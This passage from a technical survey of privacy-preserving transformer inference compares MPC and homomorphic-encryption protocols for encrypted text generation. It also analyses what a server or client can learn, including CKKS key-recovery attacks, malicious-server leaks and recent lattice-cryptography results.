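Multiplication shows why the overlap helps. Suppose the servers hold 5 in the same way, as 20, 45 and 40. The product of 7 and 5 is the sum of nine products, each multiplying a piece of 7 by a piece of 5, and for each of them some server holds both pieces:

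- Server A computes $62\cdot20 + 31\cdot20 + 62\cdot45 = 4650$, or 50.
- Server B computes $31\cdot45 + 14\cdot45 + 31\cdot40 = 3265$, or 65.
- Server C computes $14\cdot40 + 62\cdot40 + 14\cdot20 = 3320$, or 20.

The results add up to 135, which wraps around to 35. Each server then adds a random number, chosen so that the three cancel out, and sends its masked result to one neighbour. This restores the overlap for the next step. PUMA therefore doesn't need the tools that two parties use to multiply one side's share by the other's. For a matrix product, the servers do ordinary arithmetic on their shares and send messages only as large as the result.

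The nonlinear functions still take many rounds of comparisons and multiplications. PUMA approximates GELU in four pieces, with the same breakpoints that NEXUS later used and a maximum error of 0.014. Dong and colleagues found that PUMA, without retraining the models, was about twice as fast as MPCFormer, another system that relies on a third party. PUMA took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B.

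### Randomness from a dealer

A third party can also help without taking part in the computation. In SIGMA (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024), a dealer gives two parties random material before they compute. They use it for function secret sharing, which splits a function, rather than a number, into shares.

For example, two parties working modulo 10, with 5 to 9 representing −5 to −1, might share the secret 7, which represents −3, and want to know whether it is negative. The dealer has picked a random mask, say 4, and written a table whose entry at position $y$ is 1 if $y - 4$ is negative and 0 otherwise. It has split each entry into two random bits whose exclusive-or is that entry, and given each party one of the two resulting tables. The parties add their shares of the mask to their shares of the secret and reveal the sum, 11, which is 1 modulo 10. Each party looks up entry 1 in its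 own table. The exclusive-or of their two bits is 1, so the number is negative. Neither party learns this, because each sees only a random-looking bit.

Real systems compress these tables into short keys, since a table for 64-bit numbers would be too large to store. The comparison takes one exchange, whereas oblivious transfer needs several in sequence. But the parties can use each key only once, as with Beaver triples.

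SIGMA's keys are large. For BERT-base on a wide-area network with a 70-millisecond round trip and 70 megabytes per second, Huang and colleagues estimated that SIGMA would take 47 seconds with the keys already in place and 301 seconds if the dealer still had to make and deliver them. The difference is enough time to send nearly 18 gigabytes of keys. BLB reports 34.4 gigabytes of traffic for SIGMA with the keys included, which is consistent with about 17 gigabytes for each of the two parties. On BLB's slow network, SIGMA took 48.6 minutes, almost three times as long as BLB took without a GPU. SIGMA is therefore fast only if the dealer can send the keys during quiet periods and the parties can store them. In a test with a small image classifier, Huang and colleagues found that requests waited over 300 seconds once the stored keys ran short.

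### Trusting parties to stay apart

PUMA avoids the cryptography that two parties would need to multiply secrets by trusting its servers not to collude. Any two of them could combine their pieces and read the prompt, the weights and every intermediate value, and neither the client nor the model owner could detect it. SIGMA's dealer does work that two parties would otherwise do together with oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption. The dealer knows every mask, but it sees none of the masked values if it stays out of the computation. A party that learned the masks from the dealer could read everything the two parties reveal to each other.

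Non-collusion therefore depends on the organizations that run the servers, and the servers' software cannot enforce it. Huang and colleagues consider it hard to guarantee when the servers are all in one place or under one provider's control, so they treat wide-area networks as the normal case for MPC and local-network results as optimistic. A company that hosts its own model would have to find independent operators and give them shares of its weights. A hospital would have to trust that these operators are independent, which it may find no easier than trusting the company.

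Protection against malicious parties does not remove the assumption that the servers do not collude. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Mosformer, which uses function secret sharing and is secure even if a party deviates from the protocol. On BERT and GPT-2, they report online speeds comparable to or better than those of semi-honest systems such as BOLT and BumbleBee. This protection stops a server from cheating in its messages, but two parties can still follow the protocol and secretly share what they know with each other.

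The table assumes that everyone follows the protocol, and lists the trust needed beyond that.

| Design | Who exchanges messages | How often | Further trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interactive (THOR, Themis) | client and server | one request and one reply per pass | none |
| Two-party interactive (BOLT, BumbleBee) | client and server | up to hundreds of rounds per block | none |
| Hybrid (BLB, EncFormer) | client and server | several conversions per block, plus rounds for the nonlinear functions | none |
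| Client refreshing (the DNAGPT design) | client and server | about five exchanges per block | the provider trusts the client not to reconstruct the weights |
| Three servers (PUMA) | the servers with each other; the client only at the start and end | many rounds per block | no two servers pool their shares |
| Dealer (SIGMA) | two computing parties with each other; the dealer with both beforehand | rounds in every block, and new keys for every request | the dealer does not collude with either party |

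## Generating text token by token

One pass through a language model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To write a sentence, a system must use these scores to pick a token, append it to the text, look up its embedding and run the model again. Under encryption, the server cannot read the scores, the chosen token or the text so far.

The text also grows with every pass. Kanpak and Unat measured 4,715 seconds to generate one token with GPT-2 small on one Nvidia H100 when the server recomputed everything each time. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and rows of 768 numbers, like BERT-base. Ordinary software avoids the recomputation by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens, which never change, in a KV cache.

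Encrypted systems have trouble using such a cache. The packings described so far spread a whole prompt or batch over a ciphertext's slots, but a single new token of Llama 3 8B has only 4,096 numbers to fill 32,768 slots. The token's key and value also have few levels left after a chain of multiplications, and every later step has to multiply by them. Because the cache grows with each token, a bootstrapping plan that fits one step may not fit the next.

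### Who picks the next token

In the simpler loop, the server sends the encrypted logits to the client, which decrypts them, picks a token, and sends back the token's embedding in encrypted form. Each token requires one round of communication. Alternatively, the server can pick the tokens under encryption, so that the client can go offline until the text is finished. Kanpak and Unat built AR-HE to work this way.

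They calculated that leaving the choice to the client would save the server only 2.2% of its time and keep the client online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens from GPT-2 small. The 4.72 hours is based on their speed before they added a cache, 1,086 seconds per token. With the cache, 16 tokens would take about 3.6 hours.

During those hours, the client only has to do one decryption and one encryption about every nine minutes, and a 70-millisecond round trip adds little to the computation time. A hospital's server could easily stay connected that long, though a phone might not. The client-side loop also shows the client every logit, which reveals more about the weights than the chosen token does. In a two-party interactive protocol, the client already takes part in every layer, so one more round per token changes little.

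### Encrypted argmax

The simplest way to choose is to take the token with the highest score, an operation called argmax. The server needs the answer as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the slot of the winning token and 0 everywhere else. It could compare the scores one after another, but the number of sign evaluations would then grow with the vocabulary size $m$. NEXUS folds the slots instead, so the number grows with $\log m$. With four tokens and the scores [2, 7, 5, 1], folding works like this:

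1. The server rotates the scores by one place, which gives [7, 5, 1, 2], and keeps the larger number in each slot. The result is [7, 7, 5, 2]. For each pair it computes $\max(a,b) = \tfrac12(a+b) + \tfrac12(a-b)\,\mathrm{sign}(a-b)$, using the polynomial sign function.
2. It rotates this result by two places, which gives [5, 2, 7, 7], and again keeps the larger numbers. Every slot now holds the maximum, 7.
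3. It subtracts the maximum from the original scores, which gives [−5, 0, −2, −6], and applies the sign function to get [−1, 0, −1, −1]. Adding 1 gives the one-hot vector [0, 1, 0, 0].

Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so finding the highest score takes 17 such steps. The scores fill four ciphertexts of 32,768 slots, so two of the steps merge ciphertexts and the other 15 fold slots. The steps must run in sequence, and NEXUS's sign function uses about 16 levels, so the server has to bootstrap roughly once per step. The sign function is also unreliable when two scores are nearly equal.

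AR-HE selects the next token with CutMax, a 2025 algorithm that avoids comparisons by repeatedly sharpening the scores until one dominates. Squaring each entry in a row and dividing by the sum of the squares illustrates the principle. The row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.66, 0.24, 0.11), then (0.87, 0.11, 0.02), and after a third round the largest entry is 0.98. Selection is a small part of the work in AR-HE. Going from a vocabulary of 65 characters to GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens added 18 bootstraps to a step.

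The server cannot read the chosen token, so it finds the token's embedding by multiplying the encrypted one-hot vector by the embedding table. This adds up all the embeddings, with weight 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the others. AR-HE holds the text in ciphertexts that it reserves before the run, each with room for 16 tokens of GPT-2 small. The server copies the new embedding into all 16 places, clears 15 of them with a mask and adds the remaining copy to the ciphertext. It also keeps a copy of each one-hot vector, which the client decrypts at the end.

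An error at one step of this loop carries into every later step. Kanpak and Unat compared the encrypted loop with an unencrypted run on nanoGPT, a small character-level model. They generated two tokens from prompts of every length from 40 to 52 tokens, and the results agreed except at length 48. In longer runs, one prompt matched on 24 tokens out of 24, another on 16 out of 16 and a third on only five out of eight. The prompt that matched on 24 tokens was among the best of 20 they had screened. All their models had random weights, which is fine for measuring time but gives no evidence about text quality.

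### Random sampling and the order of the vocabulary

Chatbots usually draw the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Common refinements restrict the draw to the most likely tokens, but this requires many comparisons, so Rho, Seo and colleagues (2025) use plain sampling in *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models*.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The server computes the running totals (0.1, 0.7, 1.0) under encryption and draws an unencrypted random number, say 0.4. The chosen token is the first whose running total exceeds 0.4, which is the middle one. To find it under encryption, the server subtracts 0.4 from each total and applies a step function that turns negative numbers into 0 and positive ones into 1, giving (0, 1, 1). It shifts this one place to the right to get (0, 0, 1), subtracts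 the shifted vector from 1 to get (1, 1, 0), and multiplies (0, 1, 1) by (1, 1, 0) slot by slot to get (0, 1, 0), which marks the middle token. The server knows the random number but cannot tell which token it selects, because the totals are encrypted.

However, the server can only evaluate polynomials, and no polynomial has a sudden jump. Rho and colleagues prove that a one-hot vector computed this way always has an average error above zero, however high the polynomial's degree. If the approximate step function returns (0.02, 0.97, 1.00) in the example, the one-hot vector is about (0.02, 0.95, 0.03). They reduce the error by applying $3x^2 - 2x^3$ to each entry, which pushes small entries towards 0 and large ones towards 1, giving about (0.001, 0.993, 0.003).

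The cleaning fails when the random number lands close to a running total. In one example, the two largest entries were 0.46 and 0.43 before cleaning and 0.44 and 0.40 after it. The next embedding is then a blend of two tokens that are neighbours in the vocabulary. In Llama 2, neighbours are usually unrelated. For example, the token for "talking" is next to the German "zurück" ("back"). After enough of these blends, the test model stopped writing sentences and kept repeating "MS".

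The remedy is to reorder the vocabulary so that neighbouring tokens have similar embeddings and a blend of them is still meaningful. Finding the best order is a traveling salesman problem, which here means finding the shortest route through all the tokens, with the distance between two tokens depending on the angle between their embeddings. An exact solution is impractical for a vocabulary of this size, so Rho and colleagues use a fast approximation that repeatedly moves to the nearest unvisited token. This raised the average similarity of neighbours from 0.024 to 0.271, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For example, "connection" is now near "Connection", "connect" and "extension". The server can rearrange its tables once, before any request, so the new order adds no encrypted computation.

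Rho and colleagues report that reordering prevents the collapse and makes the text more coherent. They tested it in unencrypted runs that imitated the errors, using a single prompt ("Please introduce yourself.") and having GPT-4 grade the coherence of 1,500-token texts. Reordering suits sampling better than argmax, because errors in sampling spill into neighbouring slots, whereas a near tie in argmax mixes the two highest-scoring tokens, wherever they are in the vocabulary.

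### Storing keys and values under encryption

*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) packs the keys of several tokens into one ciphertext in alternating slots. With the keys (5, 6) and (7, 8) and the query (1, 2) from the earlier attention example, the cache ciphertext holds [5, 7, 6, 8], and the server spreads the query out as [1, 1, 2, 2]. Multiplying slot by slot gives [5, 7, 12, 16]. Adding a copy of this result rotated by two places gives [17, 23, 17, 23], which contains both attention scores. When a new key arrives, the server shifts it into the next free slots and adds it to the ciphertext, which takes almost no time.

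For Llama 3 8B, one ciphertext holds the keys of eight tokens, but Cachemir spreads each value vector over many ciphertexts so that the product with the Softmax result is in the alternating layout that the next matrix needs. The cache for 1,024 tokens takes about 17 gigabytes, while the encoded weights take hundreds. The same layout speeds up products with weights. At Llama's width, such a product takes 52 rotations, compared with 375 for BOLT's method with the empty slots padded.

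Cachemir also chooses where to bootstrap by searching for the fastest path through all possible levels. The paper reports that this cuts bootstrapping latency by a factor of 1.98, but that figure appears to come from the running time of the search itself. In the breakdown of one layer on a CPU, bootstrapping takes 360 seconds with or without the new placement, and the whole layer gets only about 9% faster.

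AR-HE plans its bootstraps without a search. Every stage of the computation needs a known number of levels, and the server bootstraps an input when it arrives with fewer. Levels depend only on the sequence of operations, never on the encrypted values, so the whole schedule follows from public numbers. Without the optimizations, a generated step of GPT-2 small takes

$$96\,Cn + 731\,C + 54$$

bootstraps, where $n$ is the length of the text and $C$ is the number of reserved ciphertexts. For $n = 33$ and $C = 3$ this gives 11,751, exactly the number that Kanpak and Unat counted. Skipping bootstraps whose results cannot affect the output brought the count down to 10,023. Packing several attention scores into one ciphertext before bootstrapping brought it to 2,535, and the cache to 1,072.

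The cache in AR-HE holds one key ciphertext and one value ciphertext per layer for each reserved ciphertext. The server stores keys with six levels left and values with four, exactly the number attention needs to read them. New entries have five levels to spare, so the server never has to bootstrap the cache. Reading a stored ciphertext does not use up its levels, because each multiplication produces a new ciphertext.

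*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps Cachemir's cache but computes the nonlinear functions differently, because they took over 70% of Cachemir's time per token. With only one new token, Softmax needs many exponentials but just one division per attention head. The server computes the exponentials in CKKS, which handles them well because it processes them all at once, and switches to table lookups in TFHE for the few divisions. On a CPU, a Softmax over 1,024 scores took 44.1 seconds in CKKS alone, 57.9 seconds with both exponentials and divisions in TFHE, and 22.2 seconds with this split.

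A single TFHE table is too coarse for a function as steep as $1/x$ near zero. In ROSETTA's worked example, a table with four entries covers the range from 0.1 to 2 and returns 2.963 for $1/0.22$, but the correct value is 4.545. ROSETTA splits the range into segments, narrower where the curve is steep, and stores a short straight line for each entry instead of a constant. With two segments of four lines each, it returns 4.571 for the same input.

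CryptoGen (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026, *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse*) is a two-party hybrid protocol that uses an exact homomorphic scheme instead of CKKS. Its cache has two layouts. For the prompt, each ciphertext holds one feature of many tokens, which suits a long input that the server processes all at once. For generated text, each token's features stay together, and the server adds new tokens to the free slots of an existing ciphertext. A new query therefore needs a separate multiplication method for each part of the cache.

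CryptoGen has the client refresh a cache ciphertext when its noise gets close to the limit, so the server doesn't bootstrap. The client sees only a masked version of the contents. In runs of up to 512 tokens, these refreshes took less than 1% of the runtime.

### Time per token

The table shows minutes per generated token. CryptoGen's entry is its time for one layer multiplied by 12. "Rebuilt" marks the version of Cachemir that ROSETTA's designers built for their comparison.

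| System | Hardware | Text length | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoGen | 16-core CPU | 512 | 13.1 | – |
| Cachemir | one A100 | 512 | – | 1.6 |
| Cachemir, rebuilt | one A100 | 512 | 2.6 | 8.2 |
| ROSETTA | one A100 | 512 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| AR-HE | one H100 | 33 | 9.1 | over 26 (calculated) |

The two figures for Cachemir on Llama differ by a factor of five on the same type of GPU, although the two papers share three authors. ROSETTA is 1.6 times as fast as the rebuilt Cachemir, but takes three times as long per token as the original paper reported for Cachemir. Both groups timed the parts of a step separately and added up the times. Until someone times a complete run, the only safe estimate for Llama 3 8B on one A100 is 1.6 to 8 minutes per token.

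AR-HE's times cover more work because its server also picks each token and feeds it back, whereas Cachemir's tokens, as Kanpak and Unat note, come from outside the encrypted computation. But selecting a token takes too few bootstraps to explain the gap. By Kanpak and Unat's formula, a Llama layer in AR-HE needs about 131 bootstraps per token, or 48 seconds on an H100, while Cachemir reports 1.8 seconds of bootstrapping per layer. Cachemir saves many bootstraps by fitting a single token's data into one ciphertext for most of the layer. The Llama figure for AR-HE is also only a lower bound, since it counts only bootstraps and was calculated without running the model. Kanpak and Unat estimate that a 64-gigabyte GPU could hold an 8-billion-parameter model for texts of up to 64 tokens.

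Processing the prompt adds a long wait before the first token. AR-HE needs 4,630 seconds (about 1.3 hours) to process a 32-token prompt on GPT-2 small, because the cache is still empty. Cachemir's time per token includes a share of the prompt's processing time. If that time is spread over the 448 generated tokens, the 64-token prompt takes about 1.5 hours. ROSETTA's times exclude prompt processing.

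CryptoGen takes about two minutes per token when the text is 64 tokens long and 13 minutes at 512. Zhang and colleagues claim a 4.4- to 7.6-fold speedup over BOLT, which reprocesses the whole text for each token. Their published times for a single layer give smaller speedups, 1.2-fold at 64 tokens and 3.4-fold at 512. They ran everything on one workstation, so these times probably include little network delay.

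### When to stop

A language model ends its answer by producing an end-of-text token, and ordinary software stops there. A server that picks tokens under encryption cannot detect this token, so AR-HE treats it like any other. The client fixes the number of tokens before the run, the server produces that many, and the client discards everything after the end-of-text token. Rho and colleagues likewise generated a fixed 1,500 tokens.

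If a client requests 100 tokens from GPT-2 small and the answer ends after 20, the server spends another 12 hours generating unneeded text. If the client requests too few, the answer is cut off and the client has to ask for more.

The server learns little beyond the length of the prompt and the number of tokens the client requested. It can't tell where among those tokens the answer ended, even from the time per step, because it performs the same operations whatever token comes out. Kanpak and Unat tested three different prompts and found that the number of bootstraps at each step was the same for all three. Running times varied no more between prompts than between repeated runs of one prompt.

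When the client picks the tokens, it sees the end marker and stops sending. This wastes no computation, but the server learns the exact length of the answer, which can hint at its content if the possible answers differ in length. As a compromise, the client could check the output every 16 tokens, for example, and tell the server whether to continue. The server would then waste computation on at most 15 tokens and learn only which block of 16 tokens the answer ends in.

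## What the server can learn about the prompt

The server can learn the length of an answer by watching. To read the prompt, it would have to break the encryption or reconstruct the client's secret shares. How hard that is depends on the protocol family and on whether the server follows the protocol.

### The assumption under the encryption

The client decrypts a CKKS ciphertext $(b, a)$ by computing $b + as$ with its secret key $s$. To encrypt 40 modulo 100 under the key 7, the client picks a random $a$, say 23, and a little noise, say 2, and sets $b = 40 + 2 - 23\cdot7 = -119$, which is 81 modulo 100. The server sees only (81, 23). Decryption gives 81 + 161 = 242, which is 42 modulo 100, the message plus the noise.

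In a real ciphertext, $a$, $s$ and the noise are polynomials with up to 65,536 coefficients. Without noise, the server could use a few ciphertexts of known messages to solve for $s$ by ordinary algebra. Under the ring learning with errors assumption, no efficient algorithm can even tell the noisy pairs from random ones. Adding a message to something that looks random leaves it looking random, so the server can't efficiently tell an encrypted clinical note from an encryption of zeros.

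Kanpak and Unat guarantee that the server's whole view of a run is indistinguishable from its view of a run in which the client encrypted only zeros, provided it is also safe to publish an encryption of the key under itself. The server computes every later ciphertext from the encrypted prompt and the evaluation keys, so it learns nothing more from the intermediate results.

In practice, the security of the encryption depends on its parameters, and *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* gives recommended sets. A larger modulus provides more levels but makes the encryption easier to attack, so designers who want more levels also need longer polynomials. The usual target is 128 bits of security, which means the best known attack takes about $2^{128}$ operations.

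In a two-party interactive protocol, the server holds a random share of every intermediate value, and no amount of computing will extract the prompt from that share. But the client also sends encryptions of its own shares, and in BOLT and BumbleBee these rely on ring learning with errors, as non-interactive protocols do. A server that broke one of these ciphertexts could add the client's share to its own and read the intermediate value. Oblivious transfer adds other assumptions. PUMA's three servers hold only shares, so the prompt's secrecy depends on the servers not colluding.

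### Attacks that AI found in 2026

Ring learning with errors belongs to lattice cryptography, which is based on problems about regular grids of points in spaces with many dimensions. AI systems found several new attacks in this area in 2026, but the attacks do not all concern the same problem.

The July attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures, does not affect the assumption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) estimates that recovering a key for the smallest version takes an expected $2^{38}$ operations, down from $2^{64}$. HAWK disguises a highly structured lattice by transforming it. To break it, an attacker has to recognise that two lattices are the same shape seen in different ways (Leiden University, 2026). The attack uses a symmetry specific to HAWK's lattice, and Anthropic's researchers state that it does not affect lattice cryptography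 in general.

A result from 30 November comes much closer. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by AI, that attacks lattices built from power-of-two cyclotomic rings. These are the polynomial rings that CKKS uses, and the algorithm covers some versions of ring learning with errors. A group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed it the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as roughly

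$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $n$ is the number of coefficients in each polynomial and $k$, the rank, counts the structured components of the lattice. For the smallest versions of the current US post-quantum standards, the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems.

Some of this reassurance is weaker for CKKS. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speedup appears only for extremely long polynomials, while the standards use 256 to 1,024 coefficients. Kanpak and Unat use 65,536. The exponent in the new attack's running time is proportional to $(\log n)^2$, where $n$ is the number of coefficients, so going from 256 to 65,536 only quadruples it. An exponent proportional to $n$ would grow 256-fold. CKKS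 designers also use most of the extra length to allow a larger modulus, so their encryption is no harder to break with ordinary attacks than a standard with short polynomials.

The rank also affects the cost of the attack. Before the paper's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that ring learning with errors "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", although large constants make the attack impractical. In a later update, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson added that the cost also grows exponentially with a power of the rank. The practical effect may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that part of the cost. Ring learning with errors has a very small rank, so this part of the cost protects CKKS least.

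An earlier episode hinted that CKKS is more exposed than related schemes. A 2024 paper claimed a quantum attack on learning with errors, but it contained an error. *The Paper*, a discussion on the forum of the OpenFHE encryption library, noted that CKKS's combination of polynomial length and modulus was closer to the attack's claimed range than that of TFHE or Kyber, the scheme behind one of the US standards.

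Neither CIRG nor Ryan estimates the resources the November attack would need against homomorphic encryption, so its effect on CKKS is an open question. The attack doesn't let anyone read an encrypted prompt today. But a server can store ciphertexts and wait for a quantum computer and a better algorithm, and CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. This matters more for data that must stay private for a long time, such as a patient's genome, than for a press release due out next week. Aaronson expects post-quantum cryptography to fall back on lattices without the extra ring structure. CKKS cannot easily do the same, because its slots depend on that structure.

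CIRG also mentions attacks that run on ordinary computers and target structured lattices. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a certain logic problem takes to solve, and they take only slightly less than exponential time. CIRG does not estimate how much computation they would need. They deserve at least as much attention as the quantum attack, because an attacker would not have to wait for new hardware.

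In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice results, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the companies withheld the details. Interactive protocols often start their oblivious transfers with a few elliptic-curve operations, an older kind of cryptography that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. If that step proved weak, a server that had stored the protocol messages could work out the client's choices in the transfers, and from those the client's shares.

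### What the server sees without breaking anything

In both families, the server sees when a request arrives, which network address it comes from, and which model it is for. Fan and colleagues also treat the prompt's length, the encryption parameters and the running time as public. The server cannot see the prompt's content, so it cannot screen prompts for abuse.

A client normally reuses its evaluation keys, so the server can link all requests made under the same keys even if the client's network address changes. For example, a hospital that hides its address behind a relay could still be recognised as the client that sent forty requests last week. Making new keys for every request would prevent this, but the client would have to upload them every time.

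The client can partly hide the prompt's length by padding the prompt. AR-HE, Kanpak and Unat's text generator, packs several values into each bootstrap, so the number of bootstraps stays constant until the text needs another ciphertext. Padding a GPT-2 small prompt to the next multiple of 16 tokens would therefore hide its exact length with almost no extra bootstrapping, though the filler tokens might change the answer slightly. To hide whether a prompt has 50 words or 5,000, the server would have to process every prompt as if it had 5,000.

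A server computing on ciphertexts cannot learn about the prompt by timing itself unless it can break the encryption, because its running time depends only on public values and ciphertexts it already has. It cannot take shortcuts that depend on the plaintext. For example, AR-HE performs the same number of bootstraps for different prompts.

The client, however, holds readable secrets, and in an interactive protocol the server can time each of its replies. If the client's code ran faster on some shares than on others, the server could learn something about those shares from the delays, and it already holds the matching ones. Using a fixed sequence of operations removes most of this signal. For example, the parties run the same number of Newton steps for every input, and BOLT's token-dropping option always drops half the tokens. Client refreshing needs the most care because the client handles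 unmasked intermediate values dozens of times per request. In a non-interactive protocol, the client sends only one message, so the server has almost nothing to time.

### When a shared result gives away the key

Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed in 2021 that a client using CKKS can expose its secret key by sharing a decrypted result. Exact homomorphic schemes are much better placed to avoid this.

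Suppose the client decrypts the earlier ciphertext (81, 23) to 42 and shares that number with the server. The server subtracts 81 and gets −39, which is 61 modulo 100 and must equal $23s$ modulo 100. Since 23 · 87 = 2001, which is 1 modulo 100, multiplying by 87 undoes multiplication by 23. The server computes 61 · 87 = 5307, which is 7 modulo 100, so the secret key is 7. It can now decrypt the original prompt and everything else the client encrypted under this key.

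In an exact scheme, the client would round the noise away and share 40. The server would then compute 59 · 87 = 5133 and get 33, which is the wrong key. CKKS treats the noise as part of the result, so sharing the result also reveals the noise, which was the only thing that kept the server from solving for the key.

The hospital might innocently send the raw scores back to the company to complain about accuracy, or publish them in an article that the company can read. Ordinary use does not carry this risk. AR-HE's client decrypts only the final output and returns nothing, so Kanpak and Unat conclude that the attack does not apply. A client that picks each token itself returns only a fresh encryption. Publishing generated text is much safer than publishing the scores behind it, because choosing a token discards the scores' low digits.

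The standard fix, needed only if the client shares its results, is to add enough fresh random noise to each result before sharing it to mask the noise left by decryption. If the new noise is a thousand times larger, the result loses about three decimal digits. The client has to choose the amount of noise based on the largest error the computation could have produced, which is usually well above the typical error, and each further result it shares weakens the protection. If the application needs the lost digits, the server has to use larger scale factors, which use up the modulus faster and leave fewer levels between bootstraps.

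### When the server does not follow the protocol

Both Fan et al. and Kanpak and Unat assume a semi-honest server. If the server deviates from the protocol, the privacy of the prompt and the correctness of the answer do not necessarily fail together.

A non-interactive protocol keeps the prompt almost entirely private, because the encryption hides it whatever the server does with the ciphertexts, and the server gets nothing back. The protocol does not protect correctness, however. The pair (40, 0) decrypts to 40 under every key $s$, because 40 + 0 · $s$ = 40. The server can therefore make up any reply without using the prompt, and the client's software will decrypt it as usual.

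Privacy weakens once the client reacts to what it decrypts. The ciphertext pair (0, 1) decrypts to the secret key $s$, so a server that sent this pair and saw the decrypted result would have the key. Adding noise to the result before sharing it doesn't help much here, because that defense assumes the server ran the agreed computation, and a dishonest server can multiply the pair by a large constant first.

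Much smaller reactions by the client can also leak information about the prompt. When the client picks the tokens, the server could compute under encryption a number that is 1 if the clinical note mentions HIV and 0 otherwise, multiply it by a large constant, and add the result to the score of the end-of-text token. If the client then stops after one word, the server learns that the note mentions HIV. Checking the output every 16 tokens or asking again after a nonsensical reply can leak information in the same way. A client that fixes the length in advance and never reacts to the output avoids this leak.

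Interactive protocols give a dishonest server more opportunities, because the client sends messages that depend on the server's earlier ones. Li and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that a party who refuses to send data stops the inference without endangering privacy. Other deviations are more serious. In a multiplexer, the client is the sender in one of the oblivious transfers, and the difference between its two messages is a share of a secret number. Oblivious transfer protocols that protect only against semi-honest parties may let a cheating receiver learn both messages. The server would then have both shares of the number, without waiting for the client to react to anything.

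With three servers, even a crude deviation from the protocol can go unnoticed, because a wrong share looks as random as a right one. In the PUMA example, the servers multiplied 7 by 5 and got the shares 50, 65 and 20, which add up to 35 modulo 100. If server A passes on 51 instead of 50, the shares add up to 36.

Protocols that are secure against malicious parties detect such changes, but few exist for transformers. Only two of the 15 secure transformer inference systems that Cheng, Xia and colleagues compare in *Mosformer* have this protection, Privformer and their own. Both use three servers and tolerate one that cheats. Cheng and colleagues call malicious security between two parties, the setting that matters for a hospital and a model company, an open challenge.

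The protection can make inference much slower. Privformer, the older system, is about five times as slow as Ditto, a semi-honest three-server system, on a standard transformer block. The two differ in other ways, but comparison operations alone take half of Privformer's running time on a local network and over 80% on a wide-area one.

Mosformer turns each comparison into a search for matching values, using distributed point functions, which are shared functions that equal 1 at a single secret position and 0 everywhere else. Before a request, the servers can verify that the keys for these functions are well formed. During the request, they evaluate the functions redundantly, so a false message conflicts with another copy. A comparison of 32-bit numbers takes 18 rounds and 760 bits of traffic. Falcon, the protocol that Privformer builds on, needs 1.6 times as many rounds and 3.9 times as much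 traffic.

Mosformer computes functions such as $1/x$ with lookup tables. A table covering every 32-bit input would need over four billion entries, so the servers first scale each input to lie between ½ and 1, where a table with 12 bits of precision needs about 2,000.

Overall, Mosformer ran 3.4 to 5.3 times as fast as Privformer and Falcon. It was also 1.2 to 9 times as fast as the semi-honest systems, but that comparison covers only the online phase. Mosformer moves the resource-intensive key generation to the offline phase and, like SIGMA, needs new keys for each request.

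Even Mosformer guarantees only that the servers compute correctly on whatever weights they received. With a single server under CKKS, a cryptographic proof of the answer would have to cover every operation on the ciphertexts, and neither Themis nor AR-HE includes one. The client can check the server with less computation by mixing in test prompts whose answers it already knows, since the server cannot tell an encrypted test from a real request. If the server cheats on a random tenth of requests, there is an 88% chance that it cheats on at least one of 20 tests.

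The test prompts are not secret, so anyone with a copy of a public model can supply the reference answers. For a private model, only the company can supply them, and the client learns only that the encrypted service matches the ordinary one. At AR-HE's speed, running 20 test prompts of 32 tokens through GPT-2 small would occupy an H100 for more than a day.

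## What the client can learn about the weights

The ideal-world definition protects both the company's weights and the hospital's prompt, but only some designers try to protect both. In NEXUS, Zhang and colleagues require that the client learn nothing about the server's model except the inference results. In Themis, Fan and colleagues protect only the prompt, which is reasonable for Llama 3 8B because anyone can download its weights. Galanopoulos and colleagues keep DNAGPT's weights on the server but call this an operational preference that may deter casual copying. *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (STIP, 2023) addresses a different threat, a cloud company that hosts the model for its developer.

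| System | Who must not learn the weights | What this depends on | Who holds the embedding table |
|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee | the client | the client follows the protocol | the server |
| PUMA | the client and each computing server | everyone follows the protocol, and no two servers pool their shares | the servers, in shares |
| NEXUS | the client | the client follows the protocol | the client |
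| STIP (2023) | the hosting company | the host cannot undo a secret reordering of the weights | the client |
| Themis | nobody | – | the client |
| DNAGPT design | nobody | – | the client |

A NEXUS client that encrypts embedded text must already have the embedding table, so the guarantee covers only the remaining weights. In Llama 3 8B, the table has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, or 525 million weights, which is about a fifteenth of the total. In GPT-2 small, it makes up almost a third.

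If the weights are secret and a third party hosts them, the developer has to worry about the host too. Kulkarni's *SONNI* describes an undetectable way to steal a model in this setting, even when the parties encrypt under several keys to prevent simple collusion.

### A client that follows an interactive protocol

In the earlier matrix example, the server's random mask turned the entry 7 into 73. Any other entry could have given the same 73 with another, equally likely mask, so the client learns nothing about the entry from 73, however much computing power it has.

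The nonlinear steps also end with fresh random shares. The server sends its share of the result only at the end, so that the client can add the two shares. A client that follows the protocol could have produced all the earlier shares itself with a random number generator.

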